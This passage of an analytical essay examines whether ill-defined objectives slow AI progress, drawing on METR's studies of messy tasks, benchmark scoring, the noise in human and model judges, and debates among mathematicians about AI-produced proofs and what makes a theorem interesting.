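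One way round this is to compare tasks that have the same kind of score but differ in how messy they are. METR did so in 2025, rating each of its tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as a situation that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests that the lag is constant. No task had more than 8 of the 16 properties, so the test did not cover the messiest work. METR estimated that writing a good research paper, for example, would have at least 9.

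METR also scored the same work in two ways. It gave 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The model's code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed a sample of it by hand, none was ready to use as it stood. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests. Newer models would surely do better, but the comparison is useful because only the scoring standard changed.

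Results are more favourable on work graded by experts. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared AI and human work on these tasks without knowing which was which. When the benchmark appeared in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of comparisons. By that December, the figure for GPT-5.2 was about 71%. What counted as a good answer was open-ended, but the tasks came with full instructions that specified what the client wanted.

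### How much could poor measurement hide?

Part of any apparent performance gap could come from how performance is measured. Motwani and colleagues note that even expert raters of creative writing agree only moderately, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.6. If two raters choose between two stories that are equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree 80% of the time. To agree that often, each rater must pick the better story about 89% of the time, assuming that one story really is better and that the raters make independent mistakes.

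Now suppose a new model writes the better story in 90% of pairs. A single rater of this kind would report a win rate of:

0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.81

This much disagreement would hide part of an improvement, but not most of it. The calculation is too optimistic if raters share a bias, such as a preference for long sentences, because they can then agree and still be wrong.

Using models as judges adds another problem. Motwani and colleagues had three models judge stories written before and after their rubric training, each in two ways.

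| Judge | Rubric score before | Rubric score after | Pairs in which the trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 69.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 40.0 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 65.4% |

All three judges preferred the trained model's stories when comparing pairs. But Claude 4.5 Opus gave those stories a slightly lower score on the rubric, so a developer using only that score would have concluded that the training had failed. In mathematics, where a program can check a proof, this kind of uncertainty almost disappears.

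### Solving problems in mathematics

A proof written in Lean either passes the checker or fails. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but otherwise the objective is about as good as one can be.

Passing a proof checker is a good objective only when somebody has already chosen the problem. A short program can prove the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which produces a million correct theorems that no mathematician wants. The checker tests only whether a proof is correct, and mathematicians have no agreed rule for deciding which of two theorems is worth more.

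On problems that people had chosen, AI advanced very quickly in 2026. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One problem was how large a network must be before any colouring of its links with k colours contains a triangle of a single colour. OpenAI's system proved that this size grows faster than exponentially in k, a result that Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. He noted that most of the famous problems AI had solved up to then had been solved by finding counterexamples. He doubted that AI was better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because an AI that good and that fast would have produced many more results.

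In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg describes solving difficult problems with a single prompt, including some she had tried and failed to solve herself. She says a turning point came on 8 September with the announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

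### Problem-solving as a proxy

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The signatories say that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, sometimes for decades, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that announces one solution after another can skip this process. The signatories warn that ideas nobody develops "would never become fully alive".

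Gowers gives a good example of what a proof-based objective leaves out in Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two smaller positive cubes, and likewise for every higher power. He began by taking differences between successive cubes, and then differences between those:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
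- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences again: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

Gowers found that the process always ends in a constant, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and for fourth powers is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. This did not prove the theorem, so an agent rewarded only for proofs would have received no reward. But when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

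The declaration describes a case of Goodhart's law with an unusual cause, since nobody had to cheat and the proofs are correct. Proofs went with understanding because people usually needed some understanding to find them. Once a machine can produce the proof, that correlation may no longer hold, like the one between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records.

### Disagreement about what mathematics is for

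Gowers did not sign the declaration, despite his own example. He thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among the many whose temperament the declaration seems to treat as wrong. If he is right, a company that optimises for solved problems is pursuing the actual goal of some mathematicians but a poor proxy for the goal of others.

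In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Similarly, finding one's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

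Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that usefulness and understanding cannot be separated in this way, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The longitude example fits Nguyen's case well because a sailor's question never changes. Cohn's point applies to people who don't yet know what to ask, like the client of Simon's architect. Nguyen and Cohn could both be right about different uses of mathematics.

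In the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich directs the criticism at mathematicians. Universities have long judged them by their publications, so Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for getting good at producing what universities reward. Goldberg also admits that mathematicians had never given a clear statement of their fundamental purpose. They could manage without one while the proxy, publications, was hard to optimise. Goldberg worries that AI and the existing ways of evaluating mathematicians may together leave no room for young people.

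One proposal is to change the proxy. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests that academics should get credit for novel and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have for proofs. This is closer to what the signatories want, but no program can check whether an explanation is compelling. Somebody would have to judge it, and an AI system could then train on those judgements. Model judges may also favour a model's explanation over an expert's, as Li and colleagues found with academic papers.

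### Choosing questions and definitions

Much of a mathematician's work comes before there is anything to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem of his that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do hours of work in minutes. At that rate, a job takes two-thirds of the time it used to. If the steps that AI speeds up now take almost no time, they must have been only about a third of the work.

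Some mathematicians expect people to keep choosing which questions to pursue. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a British academy's announcement that human skill in "identifying promising questions" will remain essential. This is a forecast, and experiments have so far tested a narrower ability, whether a machine can recognise what mathematicians find interesting.

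*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) is the largest test. It uses Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and three signs that people have singled out a theorem: contributors list it among the main results of its file, it appears in a curated list such as "100 theorems", or it has a name. Gangloff fitted a simple formula that predicts these choices from measurable features, such as the length of the statement and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on. Gangloff also asked a language model how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. The table shows how often each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same area, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

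| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Language model reading the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| All features of the statement and proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Those features and the language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A score of 0.81 is well above chance but too low to rely on for running a research programme. If one theorem in a hundred is a main result, about 19 of the other 99 will rank above it on average. If an agent produced thousands of theorems, people would still have a great deal to read. The language model was an open one from 2024, so current models may do better.

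Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. Gangloff compared one set of weights fitted to all three signs with weights fitted to each sign separately. For main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the separate ones 0.783, so the shared weights kept (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, of the performance above chance. For the other two signs they kept at least 98%. Fitting separate weights for each area of mathematics did no better than pooling the areas. This suggests that "interesting" is better defined than it sounds, at least for theorems that somebody had already thought worth putting into a library. Theorems that nobody has thought of are a harder case, and the features of a proof can't help anyone decide what to try to prove.

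Models' ratings can also match people's on average even when the reasons behind them differ. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online and 12 language models to rate how interesting and how difficult problems based on American school competitions were. The models' average ratings of interest accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. One half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models matched people's average ratings about as closely as another group of people did.

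But reasoning models' ratings of how interesting a problem was closely tracked their ratings of how difficult it was. One rating accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with 47% for a typical person. An agent that used such a model to choose its problems would probably tend to choose the hardest ones. Most models also failed to reproduce the spread of people's opinions. Ratings from one half of the participants would have to move by about 9.5 points out of 100 on average to match the other half's, while GPT-5's would have to move by 21.2 to match people's. This part of the study covers only 18 problems, all far from research, and the models are at least a year old.

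Gangloff wrote in early November that AI had so far worked within a fixed framework and towards fixed objectives, and that models did not yet choose questions or definitions as mathematicians do. Evidence against this appeared within weeks. In *The Singularity* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes Alpöge, who had by then moved on from the Riemann hypothesis to a long list of major problems in number theory. Alpöge wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition", which is the step Bessis called the hard part, and that everything else was ready after that.

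It does not settle the matter, because Woit could not find the definition itself in what Alpöge had posted, and the quotation does not show how far a person directed the search. The number theory problems were also famous long before, so the search may have used them to test whether a definition was any good. A definition that solves old problems is easier to recognise than one that opens a field nobody has asked about. Woit adds that most of the recent output is Lean code that people cannot read, which is roughly what the medallists feared.

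### Blocked, slowed or hard to measure

If Lipton's prediction is that an ill-defined objective blocks general intelligence, then AI should still be poor at conversation and professional work, and it is not. Every success did rely on a well-defined substitute, such as predicting the next token or pleasing a judge, which supports Lipton's account of how learning works. But these successes also show that a system can become good at a task without anyone defining what counts as doing it well, which is the opposite of what the essay predicted.

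There is better evidence that ill-defined objectives slow progress. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and the software that passed its tests had faults that were obvious to reviewers. In Motwani and colleagues' own results, a small model learned to write better stories once they changed how they scored it, so a poor reward had evidently been limiting it. Still, METR found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that the delay need not grow.

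Poor measurement is probably one of the main reasons AI has progressed more slowly at open-ended work, and it also hides some of the progress. Noisy judges obscure part of any improvement, and a health benefit can go unnoticed in a study of 40,000 visits, so AI may already be better at this work than anyone can show. But measurement and ability are hard to separate here, because developers train on what they can measure. If they cannot tell which of two answers is better, they cannot reward the better one, and the next model will be no more likely to produce it.

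It is unknown how much slower AI progress is where success has no agreed measure, but researchers have the best chance of finding out in mathematics. Proofs can be checked almost perfectly, judgements of what is interesting can be partly checked against the choices mathematicians have already made, and new definitions can't be checked until people have worked with them for some time. Researchers could test the same models on all three every year. If the models kept getting better at proofs while their judgements of what is interesting stayed about as good as Gangloff's simple formula, that would be good evidence that the missing objective was limiting their progress.
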